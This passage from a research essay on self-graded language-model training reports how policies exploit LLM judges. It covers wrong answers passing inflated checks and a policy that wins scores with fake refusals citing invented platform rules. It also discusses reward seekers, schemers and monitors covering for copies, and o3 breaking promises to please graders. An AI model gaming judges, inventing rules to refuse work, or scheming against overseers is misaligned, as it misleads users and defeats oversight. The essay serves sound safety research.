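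As a control, Zhou ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point, so DPO alone didn't cause the inflation.

Judges that played no part in the training also accepted wrong answers from the policy. The table shows the percentage of those wrong answers that each judge accepted in the run that Zhou describes as the most conservative of three.

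| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the same model as the policy | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Requiring three model families to agree helped, but the panel still passed more than half the wrong answers. Llama's figure rose least, so the errors transferred unevenly. After training, all three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their verdicts were independent, which suggests that they share some blind spots. Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

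In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Zhou found that judges that never adapted to the policy can also have many of the same blind spots.

#### When a policy is most exposed

The size of the gap follows from simple arithmetic. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

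pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · m

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the policy's accuracy, because a policy that is usually right produces few wrong answers for the judge to accept. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and the gap for Zhou's model reached about 0.74. When the models could reason at length, they started with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was about 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the model was already about 89% truthful, the judge's pass rate stayed slightly below the true rate.

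Such training is therefore riskiest on tasks the model often gets wrong, which are also the tasks where it has the most to learn. But not every run is exploited. In a replication with Gemma 3 12B, three of five runs showed the same inflation and the other two showed none, although all five differed only in their random seed.

Selecting the outputs a judge favours is enough to exploit its mistakes, even without training. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each coding problem and then picked one that the model's own judging favoured. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the real one grew from 0.20 with a single program to 0.59 with 16, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The model's weights never changed, so drift or a learned strategy can't explain the result.

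#### Making the judge answer first

Zhou proposes making the judge work out its own answer before it uses the one it is judging. When the prompt only told the judge to solve the problem first, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-problem subset. When the judge had to write down its own answer, and the procedure accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched, the acceptance rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. Llama improved similarly, to 3.5%.

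The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time, which helps explain the size of the drop. When the judge accepts only answers that match its own, a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. The more interesting finding is that a judge this capable approved so many wrong answers when it scored them directly. In the Gemma replication, however, the judge that answered first had its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the improvement there may come from the extra reasoning rather than from answering first.

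A stricter version hid the policy's answer from the judge until the judge had solved the problem. When used as the training reward, this version kept the acceptance of wrong answers at zero over about 380 cases, but it didn't make the policy more accurate. The method needs a judge that can solve the task. On coding problems, it widened the gap for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, from 0.59 to 0.64, and narrowed it for an 8-billion one, from 0.38 to 0.23. It also needs an answer that a program can compare, so it has no obvious equivalent for an essay or a piece of advice, and Zhou leaves that for later work.

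### Frozen judges are exploited too

If the main problem were that the judge can change, freezing it should help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested frozen judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had a large "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to copy its scores. Some of the small judges reasoned before scoring and others scored directly. The researchers then used GRPO to train several policies against each frozen judge for up to 1,200 steps.

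Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold-standard judge's scores for them rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty or a rubric that the gold-standard judge wrote for each request.

The judges that reasoned seemed to solve the problem, because the gold-standard scores kept rising too, but the answers that the researchers inspected were refusals. When asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful, a Llama 3.1 8B policy claimed that platform rules forbade writing text. It then added a fake marker for the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. All 100 inspected answers used this strategy.

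The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. That put it above Gemini 2.5. The trick still worked after the gold-standard judge's instructions were changed to target it.

In terms of the table at the start of this section, the old judge's score and the anchor's score both rose even though the answers had become useless. The anchor was another language model with the same weakness. Zhou's answer key was a better check because persuasive text could not affect its scores.

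A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also did little to predict how well it would work for training. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but only the policies trained with the smaller judge kept improving as scored by the gold-standard judge.

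*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that training tolerates a good deal of error in the reward. It compared 12 judges, including Qwen3 8B judging a policy of the same model. However, the researchers didn't test specifically for reward hacking, and their saved answers show worrying changes in length. In one set of runs, between 35% and 96% of answers hit the length limit by the end of training. The researchers say they can't tell whether those answers contain useful detail or padding, which matters for judging whether self-scoring ends in self-approval.

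These results weaken the case that self-scoring in particular causes exploitation, since a policy can produce wrong answers that score well whether it grades itself or has a frozen judge. With self-scoring, though, the judge can also change, and the old judge is no longer in use as a check.

### When judging got better

Some results suggest that self-scoring need not end in self-approval. Yuan and colleagues' judge agreed with human rankings slightly more often after each round, although its training included no new judging examples. If this held generally, a self-graded model might correct its grading mistakes faster than it learned to exploit them.

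Agreement with human rankings can't settle the question, though, because it measures whether a judge puts answers in the right order, and self-approval is partly about how high the scores are. A judge can get better at ordering answers while giving every answer a higher score. The test answers also came from people, so a judge could rank them better every round and still overrate the unusual answers that a policy writes late in its own training, which are the ones that matter for exploitation.

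Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, offer stronger evidence that updating a judge can help without outside labels. Their system trains three models. A Challenger writes difficult tasks, a Solver answers them, and a separate Judge scores the Solver's answers. After each iteration, the Judge trains on two kinds of pair whose order doesn't depend on its own scores:

- The Solver's answer beats the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
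- An answer that the models assemble by splitting the task into parts and solving each one beats the Solver's answer in a single attempt.

Suppose the task is to plan a week of meals for someone with a nut allergy. The Challenger might split it into choosing safe ingredients, writing the menu and making the shopping list. The Solver completes each part, and the Challenger combines them. The Judge then trains to score the combined plan higher than one the Solver wrote all at once.

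Compared with other systems that generate all their own tasks, J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher on average on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended ones. It kept improving for at least ten iterations, while the others got worse after two. It also outperformed a version of itself with a frozen judge.

Chu and colleagues chose these pairs because they think a judge trained on its own verdicts, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, may reinforce its own biases. In J-Zero, a Judge that overrates a certain kind of answer can't label that answer the winner. The loss also depends only on the gap between two scores, so raising every score equally doesn't reduce it.

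The labels rest on assumptions, however. A combined answer may contain contradictions that a single attempt would have avoided, and it is probably longer, so the pairs could teach the Judge to prefer length. The Judge also started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, so "zero data" applies to the loop but not to everything that went into the system. J-Zero is good evidence that a judge can keep improving when its training labels come from somewhere other than its own scores, but it doesn't show that a judge can improve from its own scores alone.

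## What a self-graded model might be motivated by

A trained model can aim at something other than what training rewarded. Developers can reward a model for helpful answers and end up with one that aims at long answers, or at pleasing the grader, if those aims led to the same answers during training. The difference appears when circumstances change, for example when someone replaces the judge. Here, a model's *motivation* means whatever its behaviour keeps promoting across such changes. Words like "wants" and "aims" are shorthand for this and imply nothing about feelings.

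### Carlsmith's classes

Carlsmith sorts models by how their aims relate to the reward process. He compares them to engineers at a company that wants type A widgets and judges staff by performance reviews.

A *training saint* pursues the specified goal, like an engineer who simply tries to build type-A widgets. A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* pursues a different goal that happened to score well, like an engineer who tries to build a slightly different widget and has earned good reviews so far because the two widgets are similar.

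A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* values scoring well in the reward process on the current episode for its own sake. The *episode* is the span of behaviour over which training directly pressures the model to earn reward. A *schemer* also tries to score well, but does so to gain power later for itself or other AI systems.

All four types can write identical answers during training. A saint keeps earning reward in new circumstances as long as nobody tampers with the grading, while a misgeneralized model may not. A reward seeker will exploit a flaw in the grading that a saint would leave alone. Carlsmith adds that reward seekers may differ in what they care about, which might be an evaluator's opinion for one and the number stored in a database for another. He also expects real models to mix these motivations.

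### Fitness-seekers

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that anyone who finds reward seekers plausible should take several related motivations just as seriously. He starts from the *behavioral selection model*, in which training selects among patterns of thinking according to the behaviour they cause. Reward for an action strengthens the pattern that caused it, and the strengthened pattern then influences what the deployed model does. That influence can bring long-term power.

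A *fitness-seeker* aims at influence in deployment or at something just before it in this chain, such as reward. A schemer aims at something that comes after influence, such as power. A model could also score well through what Mallen calls a *kludge*, a collection of narrower habits with no single aim.

Mallen thinks training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, which both fitness-seekers and schemers have. But a schemer also has to reason that it should score well because doing so serves its long-term goal. Training never uses the part of that reasoning that would tell the model when to stop trying to score well, so that part may gradually disappear, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker.

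Besides the reward-on-the-episode seeker, he describes a *return-on-the-action seeker*, which cares only about the rewards that follow its current action:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is usual for language models, this motivation and ordinary reward seeking lead to the same behaviour. They can differ if a model answers and then reviews its answer in one run. Suppose the answer earns 0.6, the review earns 0.9 for accuracy, and γ is 1. The return on the answer is 1.5, because it includes the later reward for the review, and the return on the review is 0.9. A return-on-the-action seeker therefore has some reason to write an answer that is easy to review, but no reason to protect that answer while reviewing it.

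A *deployment influence seeker* is motivated to be the model that developers deploy, even if that means less reward. To distinguish it from a reward seeker, Mallen suggests an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training inside a sealed environment. A reward seeker should accept and set its reward to the maximum, while an influence seeker should decline because accepting would get it replaced. The model may not believe the offer, however, and Mallen warns that training against such tests could produce models that have only learned to pass them.

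### Why reward hacking doesn't show that a model wants reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner objects to the assumption that training a model on reward gives it the goal of getting reward. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward signal over the pizza. Turner argues that reward changes the weights by strengthening whatever computation produced the answer, and that this computation need not involve any concept of reward.

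This fits the exploited judges in the previous section. Zhou's policy learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted, but DPO would make a persuasive habit more common whether or not the policy represented a judge. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the rubric appears in the judging prompt but not the answering prompt, and the policy never receives its score as input.

In a later essay, Turner (TurnTrout) distinguishes reward optimisation from *specification gaming*, finding an unintended way to satisfy the grader, such as hardcoding the outputs a test expects. He thinks nearly all the reward hacking seen so far is specification gaming. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

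Self-grading makes his distinction harder to apply. Africa and Ting prove a result about models whose own grade is their reward. If honest work can earn at most r_task at each step, and claiming full marks always earns 1, then claiming full marks is worth at least 1 − r_task more than any honest action, however much the agent values the future. With r_task at 0.7, the advantage is at least 0.3. In their experiments, the models did inflate their grades. Since the grade was the reward signal itself, this looks like reward optimisation.

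But the theorem describes the best policy for earning reward, and a trained model can approach that policy without wanting reward, because the updates reinforce any high grade it happens to write. Turner has proposed a stricter test for wanting reward. The model must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, without having been trained on instructions or examples that tell it to maximise reward. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself. Africa and Ting didn't give their models a choice between reward and the task.

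Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, because language models begin reinforcement learning already knowing what reward is, and their training text includes stories about AI systems that pursue it. Training could therefore strengthen reward-directed thinking that already exists. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes a broader objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay covers only methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards. GRPO is one of these methods. DPO strictly isn't, but the essay's reasoning about what an update strengthens seems to apply to it too.

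### When the reward process includes the model's opinion

A saint aims at something outside the reward process. This definition works when training rewards getting gold coins, and tolerably well when a frozen reward model sets the score. It is harder to apply in self-graded training, where the reward process includes the model's own opinion of its answers. A model that aims to write what it judges good looks like a saint, since anyone sincerely trying to give good advice gives the advice they judge good. It also looks like a reward seeker, because its judgement sets the score.

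The two can still be separated in principle. One model aims at good answers and uses its judgement to recognise them, while the other aims at its own approval. Suppose a developer offers each of them a change to the scoring prompt that would give every answer 5 out of 5. The first has no reason to accept, because the advice about wine stains would be no better, but the second does. This difference shows up only when someone can change the scoring.

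With an outside judge, a policy often has to choose between serving the user and raising its score, for example when it can tell that the judge overrates rambling answers. When the same weights write and judge, the policy is less likely to notice a mistake that it also makes as a judge. Self-grading may therefore remove many of the situations in which a saint and a reward seeker would act differently, which would make them harder to tell apart.

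A saint and a reward seeker are not exactly the same when a model grades itself, because the model's verdict can differ from what it can work out. Zhou's judge, for example, accepted many wrong answers to problems it could solve. A saint would rely on what it worked out, while a reward seeker would write whatever passes the quick check.

Drift also makes the line between saints and misgeneralized models depend on which judge we hold fixed. Suppose M₁ gave its highest scores to complete but concise answers, M₃ gives them to the most detailed answers, and the trained model aims at detail. If we hold M₃'s judging fixed, the process rewards detail, so the model is a saint. If we hold M₁'s judging fixed, the same model has misgeneralized. The rubric, read carefully, also counts it as misgeneralized, since the fifth point excludes anything superfluous.

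Self-grading also makes scheming easier. A schemer graded by an outside judge has to meet that judge's standard to keep its goals from being trained away. A schemer that grades itself could give high scores to answers that express its goals, and the next round of training would reinforce those goals. It would still have to hide them from any outside check, such as Claude 2's comparisons in Yuan and colleagues' loop. There is no sign that any published self-rewarding model did this, and the small ones probably couldn't.

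### Would training remove loyalty to an old judge?

Carlsmith argues that a newer reward process trains away loyalty to an old one. This argument is weaker when the policy and the judge share weights, and how much weaker depends on how far the new judge marks down the old style. Suppose some of the policy's answers still follow M₁'s standard, and the current judge scores newer-style answers d points higher. Under the exact solution behind DPO, each round multiplies the odds of an old-style answer by e^(−d/β). The table starts with 90% old-style answers and uses β = 0.5.

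| Gap between the styles (d) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 90% | 77% | 55% | 31% |
| 0.05 points | 90% | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Carlsmith's argument assumes something like the top row, where developers have changed the grading. If the model in a self-graded loop still grades by its old preferences, d is near zero or negative, and the old style persists or grows.

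Carlsmith's argument needs a judge that differs from the policy in a consistent direction, as Cooper's separate reward model does. In the CREAM experiments, by contrast, successive judges' rankings of the same answers were nearly unrelated, so d could favour the old style in one round and oppose it in the next. Training would then neither preserve loyalty to M₁ nor reliably remove it.

### What a reward seeker would do when it grades itself

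Carlsmith's reward seeker cares about the current episode, so its behaviour as a judge depends on whether judging and answering belong to the same episode. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which needn't match a transcript. If developers reward a model separately for finding mistakes in its own work, the check is a separate episode. A reward seeker would then have no reason to protect the work during the check, because its reward for checking doesn't depend on protecting it.

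Suppose a model answers a question in one turn and grades its own answer in the next, and the answer deserves 0.4. If the grade is the reward for both turns, a grade of 0.9 earns 0.9 and an accurate grade earns 0.4. If the reward for the judging turn is instead 1 − |grade − true score|, a grade of 0.9 earns 0.5 for that turn and an accurate grade earns 1.

| What the judging turn's reward depends on | Example | Grade a reward seeker gives its own weak answer |
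|---|---|---|
| The grade itself | Africa and Ting's first condition | The maximum |
| Agreement with a separate marker | Reviews by DeepSeekMath-V2's generator | The marker's likely grade |
| A meta-judge's preference | Meta-rewarding | Whatever the meta-judge favours |
| Nothing the grade can change | Yuan and colleagues' loop | No prediction |

The boundary of the episode matters less than whether a higher grade brings a higher reward. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator gets one combined reward for a proof and its review, so the two form a single episode, but the reward is still higher for an honest review. The generator also gains nothing by writing a hopeless proof because it is easy to mark. A proof that is certain to fail earns 0.24 with an honest review, while a proof with probability p of passing earns 0.24 + 0.52p on average even if the generator predicts failure.

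The last row fits the theory least well. Yuan and colleagues never trained on judgements made during the loop, so a pure reward seeker would be indifferent to the grades it gave, and any leniency would need another explanation. The same is true of Africa and Ting's second condition, where the reward didn't depend on the grade but the models still overrated their summaries. None of Africa and Ting's three conditions rewarded accurate self-grades, and a condition that did would best test Mallen's idea.

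He applies the same reasoning to a model that monitors other copies of itself. A reward-seeking monitor should report a copy's misbehaviour, because it is rewarded for doing so. He expects this to fail if the misbehaviour is too subtle for developers to recognise or if the copy can manipulate the monitor. An influence seeker might also stay silent, since a report could lead developers to withdraw the model they both run on. In self-grading, the corresponding worry is a flaw that the separate marker can't see, because a judge rewarded for accuracy has no reason to report it.

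Mallen also lists "zero-sum" reward seekers, which want to score higher than other attempts at the same prompt. GRPO rewards this because it measures each answer against its group. In URPO, the referee reads eight answers together before scoring them, so an answer would gain by making the others look worse. Lu and colleagues don't report such sabotage.

### What each motivation predicts

To tell the motivations apart, a developer has to change something and see whether behaviour follows. Take a self-graded model that writes long, detailed answers and scores them highly. Before any further training, the developer makes one of four changes:

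1. An outside judge that prefers short answers replaces the model's own judging, and the developer tells the model.
2. The developer adds a point for brevity to the rubric and tells the model.
3. M₁, which preferred shorter answers, becomes the judge again, and the developer tells the model.
4. People secretly score a sample of the answers, as a hidden anchor.

| Motivation | New judge announced | Rubric edited | Old judge restored | Hidden anchor |
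|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint, aiming at useful answers | No change | No change | No change | People and judge mostly agree |
| Misgeneralized, aiming at detail | Stays long | Stays long | Stays long | People score it lower where detail doesn't help |
| Seeker of its own approval | Writes what it rates highly | Shortens only if its own ratings change | Writes what it rates highly | People score it lower where its judgement is wrong |
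| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Shortens at once | Shortens, and uses any loophole in the wording | Shortens, if it can predict M₁ | People score it lower where the judge is wrong |
| Deployment influence seeker | Shortens if scores affect deployment | The same, but avoids loopholes developers would notice | Shortens if scores affect deployment | The same, with more care if it suspects a check |
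| Schemer | Shortens while this protects its plans | The same | The same | The same, with more care if it suspects a check |

The three announced changes distinguish models that follow the grader from models that don't. They are much less useful for distinguishing a reward seeker from a schemer, since both have reason to please whichever grader is in use. The hidden anchor measures answer quality but reveals little about motivation, because a model can't respond to a change it doesn't know about.

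Announcing a change to the judge has two problems. If a saint is told that the judge now prefers short answers, it may reasonably infer that users do too, and shorten its answers for their sake. The model may also recognise the announcement as a test.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a way to identify the schemer. It defines reward seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about what graders prefer, and instrumental reward seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about whether graders have power over the model's long-term goal. The developer of the model in the table could announce that the judge's scores no longer affect training or deployment. A schemer would then have little reason to please the judge, whereas a model that valued the score itself might keep trying to.

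Even that could fail if the model expects someone to check later. Another Redwood Research post considers developers who promise that much more capable future systems will judge past actions, and concludes that reward seekers may well respond to such distant incentives. A model that believed the promise might improve its current answers so that a future judge would rate them highly.

Developers might even intend for a model to follow an edited rubric. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests choosing in advance which reward-hacking motivation a model brings to reinforcement learning, in the hope that training will reinforce a relatively harmless one instead of something worse. If developers chose the motive of satisfying the stated scoring criteria, a model that adapted quickly to a new rubric would be a sign that the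 method had worked.

### The nearest experiments

I found no published experiment that makes any of the announced changes to a self-graded model to study its motivation. Researchers have applied hidden anchors and old judges to such models, but only to measure their answers. Zhou, for example, used an answer key and a frozen copy of the original judge.

The closest test of an announced new judge comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI, with models that other systems had graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because capable models sometimes treat such statements as a test. They changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning instead:

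1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded each authority's side into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. These described what the authorities prefer and never showed an AI system acting on it.
3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
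4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each one did the thing in question, f.

The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit R(grader wants f, other doesn't) − logit R(other wants f, grader doesn't), where logit r = ln( r / (1 − r) )

R is the rate at which the model does f, and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Swapping the preferences deals with the saint's inference about users, because the documents say that users want the opposite. The researchers needed this because, in early trials without an opposing authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a coding style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

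They applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 24% of the time after reading the reverse. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. By the formula, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

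The late version thus adjusted to new information about its grader, which gives some support to Carlsmith's guess that models come to track a reward process that can change. The same trend appeared on average for neutral coding-style choices across 14 evaluations, though it was weak or mixed on some of them. Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect. In one style test, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

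As a check, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right one, but on three of four evaluations it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges that every result fits both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else.

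Two other experiments suggest the same thing. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku a list of 52 reward-model biases and trained it to exploit some of them. It then also exploited some of the rest, apparently because it had learned that they raised reward-model scores. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

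Højmark and colleagues' method would carry over to a self-graded model fairly directly. An experimenter could fine-tune one copy of M₃ on documents saying that M₁ is the judge again and favours brevity while users want detail, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The main obstacle is that the published self-rewarding models are mostly small or old, and may not connect such documents with their own situation.

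### Do the classes describe real models?

Turner could accept the promise-breaking result and still deny that o3 was a reward optimiser. The model broke a promise to finish its task, but it didn't choose reward over the task or try to alter the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a model seeks reward to the extent that its beliefs about the grader change what it does. Much of the dispute is about which definition to use. Reward seeking in the broader sense is enough to worry a developer, because a model that keeps promises only when it thinks honesty scores well can't be relied on elsewhere.

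The late o3 version sometimes wrote about graders in its reasoning, but Turner thinks this does little to establish what motivated it. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might state a real aim or a step towards some other aim, or it might be a phrase copied from writing about AI or a loose way of referring to doing well.

The people who proposed these classes also doubt that real models will fit them neatly. Mallen calls his types idealised, expects models to have mixed motivations, and thinks even minor ones could matter. A slight interest in long-term power would hardly change a model's behaviour on an honest test, where the immediate reward is large, but it could lead a monitor to cover for a copy of itself when the risk of discovery is low. Højmark and colleagues treat reward seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so the same model might track graders when it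 writes code but not when it chats.

This doubt is stronger for self-graded models, because the model may not judge by a single standard. Mistral-7B's written verdicts disagreed with the preferences implied by its training about half the time. A model with no consistent standard can't consistently seek its own approval. "Kludge" is probably the best description of the small models in most published loops.

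Another of Mallen's types may describe a more capable self-graded model better than the saint or the classic reward seeker does. This type is an assistant that sincerely tries to do what the user wants, but has learned in training that users want whatever earns reward. Self-grading seems well suited to producing such an assistant. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that models learn to put reward first when they notice a conflict between what earns reward and what developers intend. A model that grades itself may seldom notice this conflict, because its idea of a good answer changes along with the scores. Mallen suggests that the sincere assistant might behave better if someone convinced it that the user didn't want what training rewards, whereas this would give a reward seeker no reason to change.
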